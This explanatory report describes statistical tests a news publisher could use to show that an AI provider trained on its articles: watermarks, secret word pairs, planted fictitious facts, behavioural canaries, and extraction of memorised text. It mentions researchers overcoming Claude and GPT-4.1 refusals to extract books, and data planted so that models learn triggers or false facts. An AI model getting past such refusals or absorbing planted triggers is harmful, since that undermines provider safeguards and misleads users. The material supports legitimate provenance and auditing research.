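The ranges for one pass cover four insertion points, none of which gave a detectable trace. The p-values for the existing model look somewhat better than those for the model trained from scratch, but models trained on unmarked text gave similar values, partly because of the key that suited Qwen. With the existing model, only 16 passes in bursts separated the marked runs from the unmarked ones. A provider that updates an old model with newly crawled articles may therefore be harder to catch than one that trains a new model from scratch.

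Each schedule had only two marked and two unmarked models per starting point. A useless test would separate so few models perfectly one time in six by chance, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one schedule and starting point.

The results also depended on how the tester presented the text. Models train on long stretches that contain several documents, and here each stretch was 4,096 tokens. When the researchers tested one document at a time, the p-value for the existing model after 16 passes in bursts was 0.0002. It fell to about 10⁻³⁴ when they reproduced the training stretches exactly. The regional publisher can't know how a provider arranged its articles, but the provider may have records that show it.

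The lowest share in these experiments, 0.005%, is about 18 times the share that the publisher's archive would have in a training set like Llama 3's. The archive offers far more text to score, though. If 10 million predictions remained after de-duplication, an excess of 0.08 percentage points of green tokens would be five standard deviations by the binomial formula. But a key with the half-point shift that Fernandez and colleagues describe would produce an excess six times as large in a model that wasn't trained on the archive. Scoring the whole archive helps only if the publisher can rule out such a shift, which is the purpose of ranking the keys.

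Rastogi and colleagues detected text after a single training pass, when it made up less than 0.001% of the training data. Their test may be more sensitive because it uses the probability of every token in the text, while reading mode records only whether the top prediction is green. The two studies differ in their models, texts and amounts of training data, so they don't show which method would work better for the publisher.

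### The comparison with loss-based tests

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also ran loss-based tests on the same documents and models, using the unmarked versions, and these did better than the watermark test. In the fine-tuning experiments, the AUC for raw loss was at least 0.98 in every setting, even where the watermark test was close to guessing. In the 10-billion-token runs, raw loss separated the models perfectly even after one pass, except when the text appeared at the earliest of the four points, where the AUC was 0.75.

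The gain came from pooling hundreds of documents. For single documents after one pass, raw loss had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.60, in line with the weak results Hayes and colleagues found for individual texts.

The publisher doesn't have the known non-members from the same source that raw loss needs to set a threshold, or the reference models that the more elaborate tests also need. The researchers had both because they trained all the models and decided which of the invented stories each one was trained on. Even so, LiRA, one of the elaborate tests, performed badly with too few reference models. The watermark test needs neither non-members nor reference models, but it works only on text marked before publication.

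A judge cannot tell from a high AUC how often an accusation would be wrong, because AUC averages over all possible thresholds. *Perturb Your Data* reports the AUC of its own watermark test on a small Pythia model, and even where the AUC was high, the test detected members poorly at a false positive rate of 1%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues accept that loss-based tests separate the cases better, but point out that none of these tests gives a p-value without further assumptions or calibration data.

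## Testing a model that returns only text

Raw loss, reading mode and the canary rank test all require the model's predictions for a text the tester chooses. As an ordinary customer, the regional publisher can't get those predictions from most commercial chatbots. It can only send prompts and study the answers, trying to extract its articles or looking for a mark strong enough to show up in text the model writes itself.

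### What the interfaces return

Some programming interfaces return log probabilities with each answer, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the chosen tokens and a few alternatives. A tester can calculate a loss from them, but fewer models offer them than before. Dong (2025) announced them for Google's Gemini models in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* in July 2025, but Gemini 3.0 Pro came out without them four months later. The table combines a survey in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) with OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and a forum post by a developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*.

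| Provider | Models | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | For up to 20 tokens at each position |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | For up to 5 tokens, in some configurations |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None, because reasoning is always on |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | For up to 20 tokens |
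| Google | Gemini 3.0 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash | None |
| Anthropic | All Claude models | None |

Even these log probabilities may be of little use, because they describe the model's own answer. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some commercial interfaces don't return them for text that the tester supplies, in which case the publisher can't run the canary rank test. Reading mode would take a separate call for every token, or 40 million calls for the archive, and a chatbot may comment on a fragment of an article instead of continuing it.

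*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log probabilities. Many of these endpoints serve open-weight models, which a tester could download anyway. Providers have a commercial reason to withhold log probabilities, because studies cited in the paper used them to work out parts of a model's internal design.

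Its main experiment gives some idea of what a tester loses without log probabilities. It compared ways to detect when a provider had quietly changed a model. Hourly checks cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $146 with a leading method that compares generated text, and the log probability method was also more accurate. Detecting training data is a different task, so the 1,000-fold difference in cost may not carry over.

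### A secret list of word pairs

Huang and colleagues designed their watermark for testers who see only text. It makes certain pairs of ordinary words appear in the same document more often than they otherwise would:

1. The owner ranks the words in the collection by how many documents contain them and keeps those ranked from about 50th to 500th. These 450 or so words form about 100,000 pairs. A computer draws 250 pairs at random, and this list is the secret key.
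2. For each document, software finds the secret pairs of which only one word is present. A language model decides whether the missing word could go in, or the lone word come out, without changing the meaning.
3. A second model makes those edits and leaves the rest of the text alone. The researchers went through steps 2 and 3 three times.
4. To test a suspect model, the tester sends it a neutral prompt thousands of times, such as a request to write an exam question, and collects the outputs.
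5. For every candidate pair, secret or not, the tester measures the correlation between the two words in the outputs, then subtracts their correlation in the unedited documents. If the difference is at least 0.03, the pair counts as raised.
6. The tester checks whether raised pairs are more common among the secret pairs than among the rest.

The correlation is 0 if the presence of one word doesn't help predict the presence of the other, and 1 if they always appear together. Removing a word that appears without its partner therefore raises the correlation, as does adding the partner. In one exam question, "Which best describes what keeps the Moon orbiting around Earth?", the edits added "found" and "scientists" and removed "orbit". The result was "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?"

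Suppose there are N candidate pairs, of which d are secret and K are raised, and x of the secret pairs are among those raised. The p-value is the probability that a random draw of d pairs would include at least x raised ones:

p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, d − i) / C(N, d), summed over i from x upwards

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back.

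Suppose three of ten candidate pairs are secret, and the suspect model's outputs raise four pairs, including all three secret ones. There are 120 ways to draw three pairs from ten, and four of those draws contain only raised pairs, so the p-value is 4/120, or 0.033. In a test of realistic size, the outputs might raise 10,000 of 100,000 pairs. If 250 of the 100,000 are secret, about 25 of those would be raised by chance. If 42 are raised, the p-value is about 0.0006.

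The calculation works for any model, for the same reason as the canary rank test. If the provider never used the edited documents, its model's outputs are independent of the random draw. The outputs determine which pairs are raised, and the draw picks 250 pairs without regard to which ones are raised. This holds however the provider trained the model, even if the outputs resemble one another or some pairs share a word.

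The prompt contains no marked text, so the model can't copy the mark from it. The tester must still turn off web search and set the 0.03 threshold without using the secret key. As with ranked watermark keys, the false positive rate is an average over all possible keys. The researchers tested 1,000 random keys on each of two models that had not trained on marked text, and the false positive rate generally stayed at or below the stated level.

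### How well word pairs work after fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues marked 1,000 questions from each of three exam benchmarks, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy. They fine-tuned four models with two to nine billion parameters on each set for three passes, using five different keys, and collected 20,000 outputs per test. The word pairs gave a p-value below 0.05 in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 for TRACE, another text-only watermark test, and 10 for counting green tokens in generated text. The green-list watermark in this comparison was weak, with a bonus of 1, compared with 4 in the experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

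Access to the model's predictions could still help. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, reading mode gave a typical p-value of about 10⁻⁸ on MMLU, compared with 10⁻⁴ for word pairs, but word pairs did better on the smallest models.

The researchers then diluted the marked ARC-Challenge questions with up to 50,000 abstracts of research papers. The table shows the median p-values over five keys.

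| Model | Undiluted | 3.3% marked | 1.6% marked | 0.7% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The larger models kept a detectable trace for longer, which is encouraging because commercial models are larger still. But all these results are for fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues leave pretraining for future work. Even 0.7% is more than 2,000 times the share that the publisher's archive would make up of a training set like Llama 3's. For now, the method suits a data owner who suspects that a provider fine-tuned a model on the owner's documents, for example to build a news assistant.

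Light editing by the provider had a limited effect on detection. The researchers deleted words at random, replaced words with synonyms or inserted emojis, at a rate of 20% or 30%. In eight of nine such tests on the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the average p-value stayed below 0.01, and in the ninth it was 0.03. These tests used only one key per benchmark. As with other watermarks, a complete rewrite could remove the mark.

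Any good commercial model can make the edits, because the owner doesn't need to control how the model picks its words. A language model judged that 4% to 7% of the edited questions no longer meant the same as the originals. If the rate for news were also 4%, about 2,000 of the publisher's 50,000 articles would need correcting. But articles are much longer than exam questions, and nobody has tested the method on them.

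### TRACE

*Leave No TRACE* marks documents by rephrasing them with SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind. At each position, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a series of random-looking zeros and ones for every token in the vocabulary. The rephrasing model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities and pairs them off in knockout rounds, where a token with a one beats a token with a zero. The final winner goes into the text. Averaged over all keys, each token keeps its original probability.

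The tester prompts the suspect model with questions or document openings from the dataset and scores the answers with the key. The average score should be 1/2 if the provider didn't train on the marked text. A watermark has little influence where one word is almost certain, so the tester uses a second model to find positions where several words were plausible and scores only those.

In the paper's main experiment, three models fine-tuned on four sets of questions and answers gave p-values between 0.05 and 10⁻¹⁷², from fewer than 1,000 answers each. After further training on 2.9 million unmarked examples, one model's p-value was still about 10⁻³⁶. The much weaker results in Huang and colleagues' comparison may come from their short exam questions, which leave the model less choice of words.

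The error rate is less convincing. Twelve checks on models that had not trained on marked text produced no false alarms, but six of the p-values were 0.98 or higher. A well-calibrated test gives a p-value that high in about one check in fifty. This suggests that the scores vary more than the formula allows, and that another key could produce p-values that are too low, leading to a false accusation against an innocent provider. Ranking the true key against random ones, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues do, would be safer.

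Choosing what share of positions to score is another weak point. *Leave No TRACE* keeps 40% of the tokens in one experiment and 10% in another, and Huang and colleagues found that the best share differed between models and datasets. The tester has to fix the share beforehand instead of trying several and reporting the best result.

Rephrasing loses the owner's original wording, even though the inventors call the watermark "distortion-free". That term refers to the rephrasing model's probabilities. When Huang and colleagues used SynthID-Text to rephrase MMLU questions with a small Llama model, 16% no longer had the same correct answer according to their judge, compared with 4% when the stronger GPT-5 edited word pairs.

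### Invented facts

A tester can also ask the model about a fact that exists only in the marked data. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues explain how to plant such facts. A language model invents a name, such as Heritage Pie, and lists 50 possible values for each of several attributes, in this case the pie's country, meat, vegetable and fruit. A computer draws one value from each list, and another model writes many different documents about the result, a dish from Argentina with pheasant, okra and papaya. A filter that removes duplicates is likely to miss these documents because their wording varies.

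The researchers added 1,000 such documents to 100 million tokens of ordinary text, further trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the mixture, and then fine-tuned it to answer trivia questions. They asked it about each attribute 100 times, and 76.5% of the answers contained the planted value. This was 15.8 standard deviations above the average for random combinations of values.

As with canaries, a verifier should prefer the planted combination's rank to that figure. Four lists of 50 values allow 6.25 million combinations. If the most frequent answer to each of the four questions is its planted value, the planted combination ranks first and the p-value is 1 in 6.25 million.

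The trace has to be repeated across many documents to give a reliable signal. In small models trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, it took about 256 documents, and the signal weakened when the training data grew to a billion tokens.

Cui and colleagues would hide the documents in the code of web pages, where only software finds them. The visible article stays unchanged, which neither of the other two methods allows. But the publisher's site would contain hundreds of false statements. Software that reads pages for legitimate reasons could also pick up these statements, and a chatbot that learned them would repeat them to its users.

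### Private documents in reinforcement learning

Business customers often upload contracts or reports for a chatbot to consult, and the main providers say that by default they don't train on these. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes a way to check whether such documents influence reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a reward model learns from users' ratings which answers people prefer, and the provider then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The chatbot memorizes little text word for word in the process. A test that planted ordinary random strings in the documents had an AUC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

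The auditor uploads documents containing a random marker and asks questions that include an instruction to put an odd string, such as ZXYPRKLMQST, near the start of the answer if the marker is present. The auditor tends to give good ratings to answers that comply. If the provider trains on the documents together with the questions, answers and ratings, the chatbot should become slightly more likely to produce the string when it sees the marker.

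The researchers trained 100 small models for each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without. When marked interactions made up 1% of the training data, the test detected 67% of the violations in question answering and 60% in meeting summaries, at a false positive rate of 10%. At 0.1%, the signal disappeared. Reinforcement learning datasets are small, so 1% might be only a few hundred to a few thousand rated conversations.

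The auditor can upload documents, ask questions and rate answers through an ordinary account, but the final measurement requires token probabilities. It compares the log probability of the string at a fixed point in an answer when the document contains the marker and when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues point to the log probabilities that OpenAI and Google offer, but many newer models no longer return them. The test also requires log probabilities for a string that the auditor supplies.

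They suggest estimating the effect from repeated answers instead. The average difference in the question-answering task was about 0.08, which makes the string 8% more likely. Even if a model produced the string in 1% of answers without the marker, distinguishing 1% from 1.08% would take roughly 180,000 answers to each version for 80% power at a 5% threshold. A random string would appear in far fewer than 1% of answers, so sampling is hardly practical.

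The threshold is also a problem for an outsider, because it comes from 50 compliant models that the researchers trained themselves. Ranking the string against random alternatives would not replace these models, because a compliant provider may still train on the questions and answers, which also contain the string. A 10% false positive rate is too high for an accusation anyway. If one provider in ten breaks its promise, only 43% of accusations would be correct.

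### What the queries cost

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The estimates below include only output tokens because the prompts are short. They assume that each answer uses 200 tokens of hidden reasoning, which are billed as output. Sending the prompts in batches halves the price.

| Test | Answers | Tokens per answer, with reasoning | Cost |
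|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact with four attributes | 400 | 250 | $5 |
| TRACE | 1,000 | 300 | $15 |
| Word pairs, exam questions | 20,000 | 250 | $250 |
| Word pairs, news stories | 20,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 |

Marking the documents costs more than testing for the mark. Three rounds of word-pair edits take nine model calls per article, or 450,000 for the archive. At the same prices, those calls cost about $10,000, excluding any reasoning tokens, though a cheaper model might be good enough.

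These sums are small for a lawsuit, but they assume a trace as strong as the one in the experiments. With 20,000 outputs, chance alone moves a measured correlation by about 0.007, and this error shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs. Detecting a trace ten times weaker would therefore take 100 times as many outputs, which for news stories means two million outputs and $100,000.

Rate limits hardly matter to a paying developer. OpenAI's lowest listed tier allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute, enough for 20,000 news stories in about 20 minutes or two million in a day and a half. Someone typing one prompt a minute into a chat window would need 42 working days for 20,000 stories. A quick test is also safer because the model may change during a slow one. Chauvin and colleagues monitored six hosting companies and detected 0.8 to 2.2 changes per model endpoint per year.

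The interface may also restrict the settings. Huang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, to 1.0, but customers of GPT-6 Astra can't set it. This restriction doesn't affect the p-value of the word-pair test, but it may affect the test's power. None of the experiments used a model that reasons before it answers.

A provider's terms of use may forbid automated testing, and the provider can easily spot 20,000 copies of the same prompt and close the account. The publisher could vary the wording, since Huang and colleagues got p-values below 0.001 with each of four different prompts. But if it does this to evade a ban, the provider can use that against it in court. It is better to have a lawyer read the terms before the first query and, if they forbid the test, to ask the provider or the judge for permission.

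If the provider cuts the test off after 5,000 outputs, the publisher may still have enough, since 5,000 gave a p-value below 0.01 on all three benchmarks with the eight-billion-parameter Llama. The result remains valid as long as the timing of the cut-off did not depend on the key, but not if the publisher checks the p-value as the outputs come in and stops when it first falls below 0.01.

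## Recovering the training text from the model

Extraction works on the regional publisher's 50,000 existing articles because, unlike canaries and watermarks, it doesn't depend on a random choice made before publication. An ordinary passage could have continued in a vast number of ways, so if a model reproduces a long enough stretch of a reporter's paragraph exactly as the newspaper printed it, luck is not a credible explanation. The simplest form of the test needs only the model's text output.

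In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT in the first large-scale extraction from a commercial model. They counted an output only if at least 50 tokens exactly matched a collection of the kind of text that providers probably train on. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

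### Fifty tokens of prompt, fifty of target

In the standard procedure, the tester takes 100 tokens of a text (roughly 75 words), prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The model uses greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output.

Greedy decoding can miss text that a model has memorised. Suppose a model has memorised the publisher's report on a pool closure almost perfectly, but at one point in the target text it gives "library" a probability of 55% and the printed word, "pool", 45%. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable word, "library", so the test fails every time. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would instead produce the printed text in up to 45% of attempts.

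*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore replaced the single attempt with a probability. The tester multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the 50 target tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

p = p(token 51) × p(token 52) × … × p(token 100) = e^(−50 × loss)

If each of the target's 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole target has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a target as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. At that threshold, someone who sent the same prompt 3,000 times would have a 95% chance of seeing the target at least once. With open weights, the tester doesn't need to generate any text, because a single pass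 of the model over the 100 tokens of prompt and target gives all 50 probabilities.

As the formula shows, this score is another form of the loss, which membership inference also uses. Extraction requires a far more extreme value, which a model not trained on the passage should almost never reach.

### The odds of a lucky match

Such a model would produce the text less often if many other outputs were plausible. Zhang and colleagues give three examples. After "1 2 3 4", almost the only plausible output is "5 6 7 8". After an instruction to repeat a random string, the only plausible output is that string. But the opening of a New York Times report about Russian bounties on coalition soldiers has an enormous number of plausible continuations.

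They treat extraction as a rank test, like the one for canaries, in which the real passage has to come first among all plausible outputs for at least one prompt. This gives a rough bound:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

Each prompt gives the model one chance to produce the passage by luck. The number of plausible outputs depends on how predictable the text is, measured in bits per token. One bit per token is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens at every step, so a 50-token passage has 2^50 plausible versions. The table shows the bound for 1,000 prompts.

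| Bits per token | Plausible versions of a 50-token target | Bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.6 | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.4 | 10⁶ | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,024 | 0.98 |

The last row is not evidence of training, and formulaic text such as a weather forecast or the standard ending of a court report may well belong there. An average of 0.2 bits per token equals a probability of 87% per token, which is enough to pass the 0.1% threshold of Cooper and colleagues. A passage that any competent model can predict this well will therefore count as extracted even from a model that never trained on it.

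The bound assumes that a model not trained on the passage would find all the plausible outputs about equally likely. A canary test doesn't need this assumption because the canary is chosen at random, but the end of a news story isn't. Reporters tend to use common phrasing, which language models are built to predict, so the real continuation is often more likely than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption a simplification and concede that the prompts and plausible outputs are hard to count in practice. The figure of 10⁻¹² is best treated as a reason for choosing long, unpredictable passages, and a publisher shouldn't present it to a judge as a measured error rate.

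The publisher can at least measure how predictable its chosen passage is, using a model released before the article appeared. An average for the whole article isn't enough, because even an unusual story may contain a predictable passage, such as one giving the council leader's full title and the rules for lodging an appeal. An older model will usually predict the text less accurately than a newer one would, even one not trained on the article, so the estimate errs in the publisher's favour and needs a safety margin.

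The count of prompts has to include every prompt the publisher tried. If it tests one passage from each of 50,000 articles with 1,000 prompts apiece, the bound at one bit per token rises from about 10⁻¹² to 4 × 10⁻⁸. Accepting near matches raises the bound even more. With two equally likely tokens at every position, about 2.4 million strings differ from the target in at most five of the 50 places. If all of them count as matches, the bound for one passage rises to about 2 in a million.

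### Short matches and prompts that contain the answer

To measure how often a model matches text it wasn't trained on, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff. With 10-token targets, the 32-billion-parameter model completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be false. With 50-token targets, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and one later passage, whose text was found to predate the cutoff.

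Extraction studies usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper (2026), who also worked on most of the extraction studies discussed here, defends this minimum in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The paper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports recovering up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from fine-tuned commercial models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* divided each book into excerpts, prompted the model with a detailed summary of each excerpt, collected 100 outputs per summary, and counted every run of five words that matched the book anywhere.

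For a book of 300 excerpts, this means 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. At one bit per token, a run of five words has only about 100 plausible versions, so the bound offers no protection. The summaries also supply names, events and distinctive phrases. The researchers discarded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model can still assemble new matches from words in the summary.

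Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, some hundreds of words long, are genuine extractions. But Cooper objects that nobody can interpret the coverage figure, because the researchers didn't run the same test on books the models couldn't have seen. Cooper published the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in court.

The test is useless if the prompt contains the answer. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports that a chatbot version of OLMo 2, when asked to repeat a passage word for word, succeeded with 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of later passages it had not trained on. Automated searches for a prompt that elicits a chosen text are also risky, because they try so many candidates. One such search in the paper got Llama 2 to predict a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals,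 long after the model's training. The prompt it found was a jumble of 22 tokens that included several of Brunson's words.

The publisher should therefore use short prompts taken from the text before the target passage, and repeat the test with articles that the provider can't have used. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that it is often hard to be certain that a text was absent from the training data, so this control will never be perfect.

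### The same words from another source

A long, distinctive match shows that the model learned the words, but not necessarily from the publisher's website. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested how much this matters by deleting text from the training data and training again, which is the comparison the null hypothesis describes.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They collected the 50-token training sequences that each model could complete exactly when prompted with the first 25 tokens, about 152,000 of them for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The 25-token targets were half the usual length. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences and trained new models from scratch, which still completed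 up to 40% of the deleted text.

The researchers searched the training data for a random selection of these sequences and found near-copies of every one, which the filter had missed because of small differences. When they deleted every stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, the new models completed only about 1%. These completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had produced a distinctive passage independently.

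The experiment supports the claim that long matches come from training, but undermines the further claim that they come from a particular copy. The 40% figure covers only short targets that a model had already completed once, so it isn't a false positive rate for news articles. The problem could be worse in practice for widely copied text, because Liu and colleagues removed every exact copy from the dataset, whereas a provider that skips the publisher's site may still collect identical copies from other sites.

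*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* objects that near-copies are effectively training data, so completing them is memorisation and no argument against extraction. That is a fair reply if the question is whether the model memorised the passage, but it isn't enough for a judge to decide whether the provider took the publisher's articles.

Much of a regional newspaper's text also appears elsewhere, because its reports quote press releases and council minutes, news agencies supply some of its stories, and other sites republish its own. A recovered passage is better evidence if the newspaper's own reporter wrote all of it and a search of web archives finds no other copy. Several hundred words in the original order, including dull transitions that nobody would quote, are stronger evidence still. If the publisher corrected a mistake in the copy it licensed to a news portal but left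 it on its own site, the mistake can help show which version the model was trained on. Like a canary, though, it doesn't show how that version reached the provider.

Near-copies also weaken a provider's defence. Liu and colleagues created up to 2,000 damaged versions of recent texts, including an excerpt from a New York Times article, by replacing tokens, changing capital letters or cutting the text into pieces. Models briefly fine-tuned on some kinds of damaged versions could reproduce the original text, even though no damaged version shared a long run of tokens with it. Finding no exact matches in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a model never learned the article.

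### Books in open-weight models

Most evidence on how often extraction succeeds comes from books. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies are known to have used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and computed the probability of the second half of each window given the first half. For *The Great Gatsby*, this gives about 27,000 overlapping tests.

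By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers recovered a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel starting from only its first few words.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* later measured the probability that the same model gives to books it had never seen. It paired four books from Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors, published after the model's cutoff. The researchers removed quotations of older text from the newer books, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a Hunger Games novel. The most predictable 50-token stretch left in each newer book had a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which is equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.8 bits per token. One bit per token therefore looks like a cautious assumption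 for books of this kind, though local news may be more formulaic.

Zhang and colleagues objected that the two groups compared in membership inference differ in date, and the same objection can be raised against comparing older books with newer ones. The objection is weak for a passage with a probability of 0.1%, because the difference in date would have to explain a gap of 18 orders of magnitude. It is much stronger for a passage just above the 10⁻²¹ level, which nobody could ever get the model to produce. The researchers themselves classify their statistical test as a form of membership inference.

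This distinction greatly affects the results. Measured by comparison with Dan Brown's newer novel, Llama had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book consisted of passages that the model had a 95% chance of reproducing exactly within 100,000 attempts. A data owner relying on extraction alone should claim the smaller figure.

By the same comparison, the shares for two other books were 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The researchers extracted practically nothing from *Killer Instinct*, a 2006 thriller, although it was also in the training data. A failed extraction is therefore no evidence that the provider left a book out of the training data.

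### Books in commercial models

Chatbots are harder to test because they may comment on a text or refuse the request instead of continuing it. In two US copyright cases decided in 2025, the judges noted that the authors who sued had shown no compelling evidence that the models reproduced their books.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model only the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied, but the researchers had to overcome refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1.

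Outputs this long contain small errors, so the researchers used a measure designed to tolerate them without counting coincidental matches. Software finds identical runs of words that appear in the same order in the output and the book. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in these passages divided by the length of the book in words.

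For the first Harry Potter novel, recall was 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% with Grok 3. In most experiments, recall was 10% or less. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and they mainly report the run that recovered the most text.

Proving that a model was trained on a book doesn't require recovering most of it, however. The table lists the longest near-verbatim passage from each of four books and the cost of the requests for more text.

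| Book | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 9,070 words ($2.44) | 6,337 words ($8.16) |
| *The Hobbit* | 571 words ($0.52) | 1,816 words ($23.40) |
| *Frankenstein* | 448 words ($0.38) | 275 words ($77.12) |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 138 words ($0.36) | 836 words ($42.36) |

The shortest of these passages, at 138 words, is about 185 tokens long. Even at 0.2 bits per token, where a 50-token match was worthless as evidence, it would have more than 10¹¹ plausible versions, and the bound for 1,000 prompts would be below one in 100 million. The matching allows small gaps, which weakens this somewhat. A longer match can thus make up for predictable text, so a publisher with a formulaic house style would do better to look for whole paragraphs.

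As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' cutoffs. None of the models got past the opening. One control book can't establish a low error rate, and the case for these results rests on the length of the matches. Extraction failed in the same way for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is also in Books3. Extraction is easier for a copyright owner whose book is famous.

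Ahmed and colleagues finished these experiments in September 2025 and told the four companies about their results that month. When they checked again in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The experiments don't cover any model released in 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

### Local news and photographs

The evidence is thinner for news. Cooper describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and then recovered passages of more than 50 tokens from New York Times articles. Anyone who repeats this has to show that the fine-tuning examples didn't contain the articles. The Times is quoted and copied far more than a regional paper, so its text should be easier to recover.

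The Wikipedia experiment gives a rough idea of how many matches the regional publisher might find if it can prompt the model directly. If the model had trained on all 50,000 articles and completed 0.74% of them, the publisher would find about 370 matches. The real number would probably be much lower, because local stories have far fewer copies than Wikipedia entries. A rate of one in 10,000 would give five matches.

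Five genuine matches could be enough to prove that the model had learned those five passages, but the publisher would first have to identify them. In the same experiment, one in 5,000 of the later passages matched because its text was older than it seemed. At that rate, the archive would produce ten matches from recycled text, twice the number of genuine ones. The total number of matches therefore proves little, and someone has to trace the origin of each matched passage. Even then, the publisher would need other evidence to show that the model had learned the rest of the archive.

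Picture agencies can attempt something similar. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had extracted training images from diffusion models. But a tester can't count alternative tokens in a picture, so the bound for text doesn't carry over directly. The tester also has to decide how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. A street scene with the same passers-by in the same positions would be hard to explain as coincidence, while a shoe on a white background could resemble thousands of other photographs. If the agency has licensed the picture to many websites, it must also show which copy the provider used, as the publisher must.

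## Where each test relies on trust in the provider or the data owner

After the publisher releases the marked text, the provider alone cleans it, removes duplicates, trains and updates the model, and decides how much of the model customers can see. Failures in these steps mostly cause the test to miss training that took place. The judge also has to rely on the publisher's account of how it chose the mark, where it published it and how many tests it ran, and failures on the publisher's side can make an innocent provider look guilty.

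### What routine processing removes

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current deduplication process. The developers first remove documents with identical content, then group documents that share many short runs of tokens and compare the pairs in each group. If a pair is similar enough, they delete the lower-ranked document, with rank based on source and quality. They accept that this process removes some documents wrongly. They also remove designated test sets, so the owner of a marked benchmark may find no trace of it because the provider excluded it, as the owner wanted.

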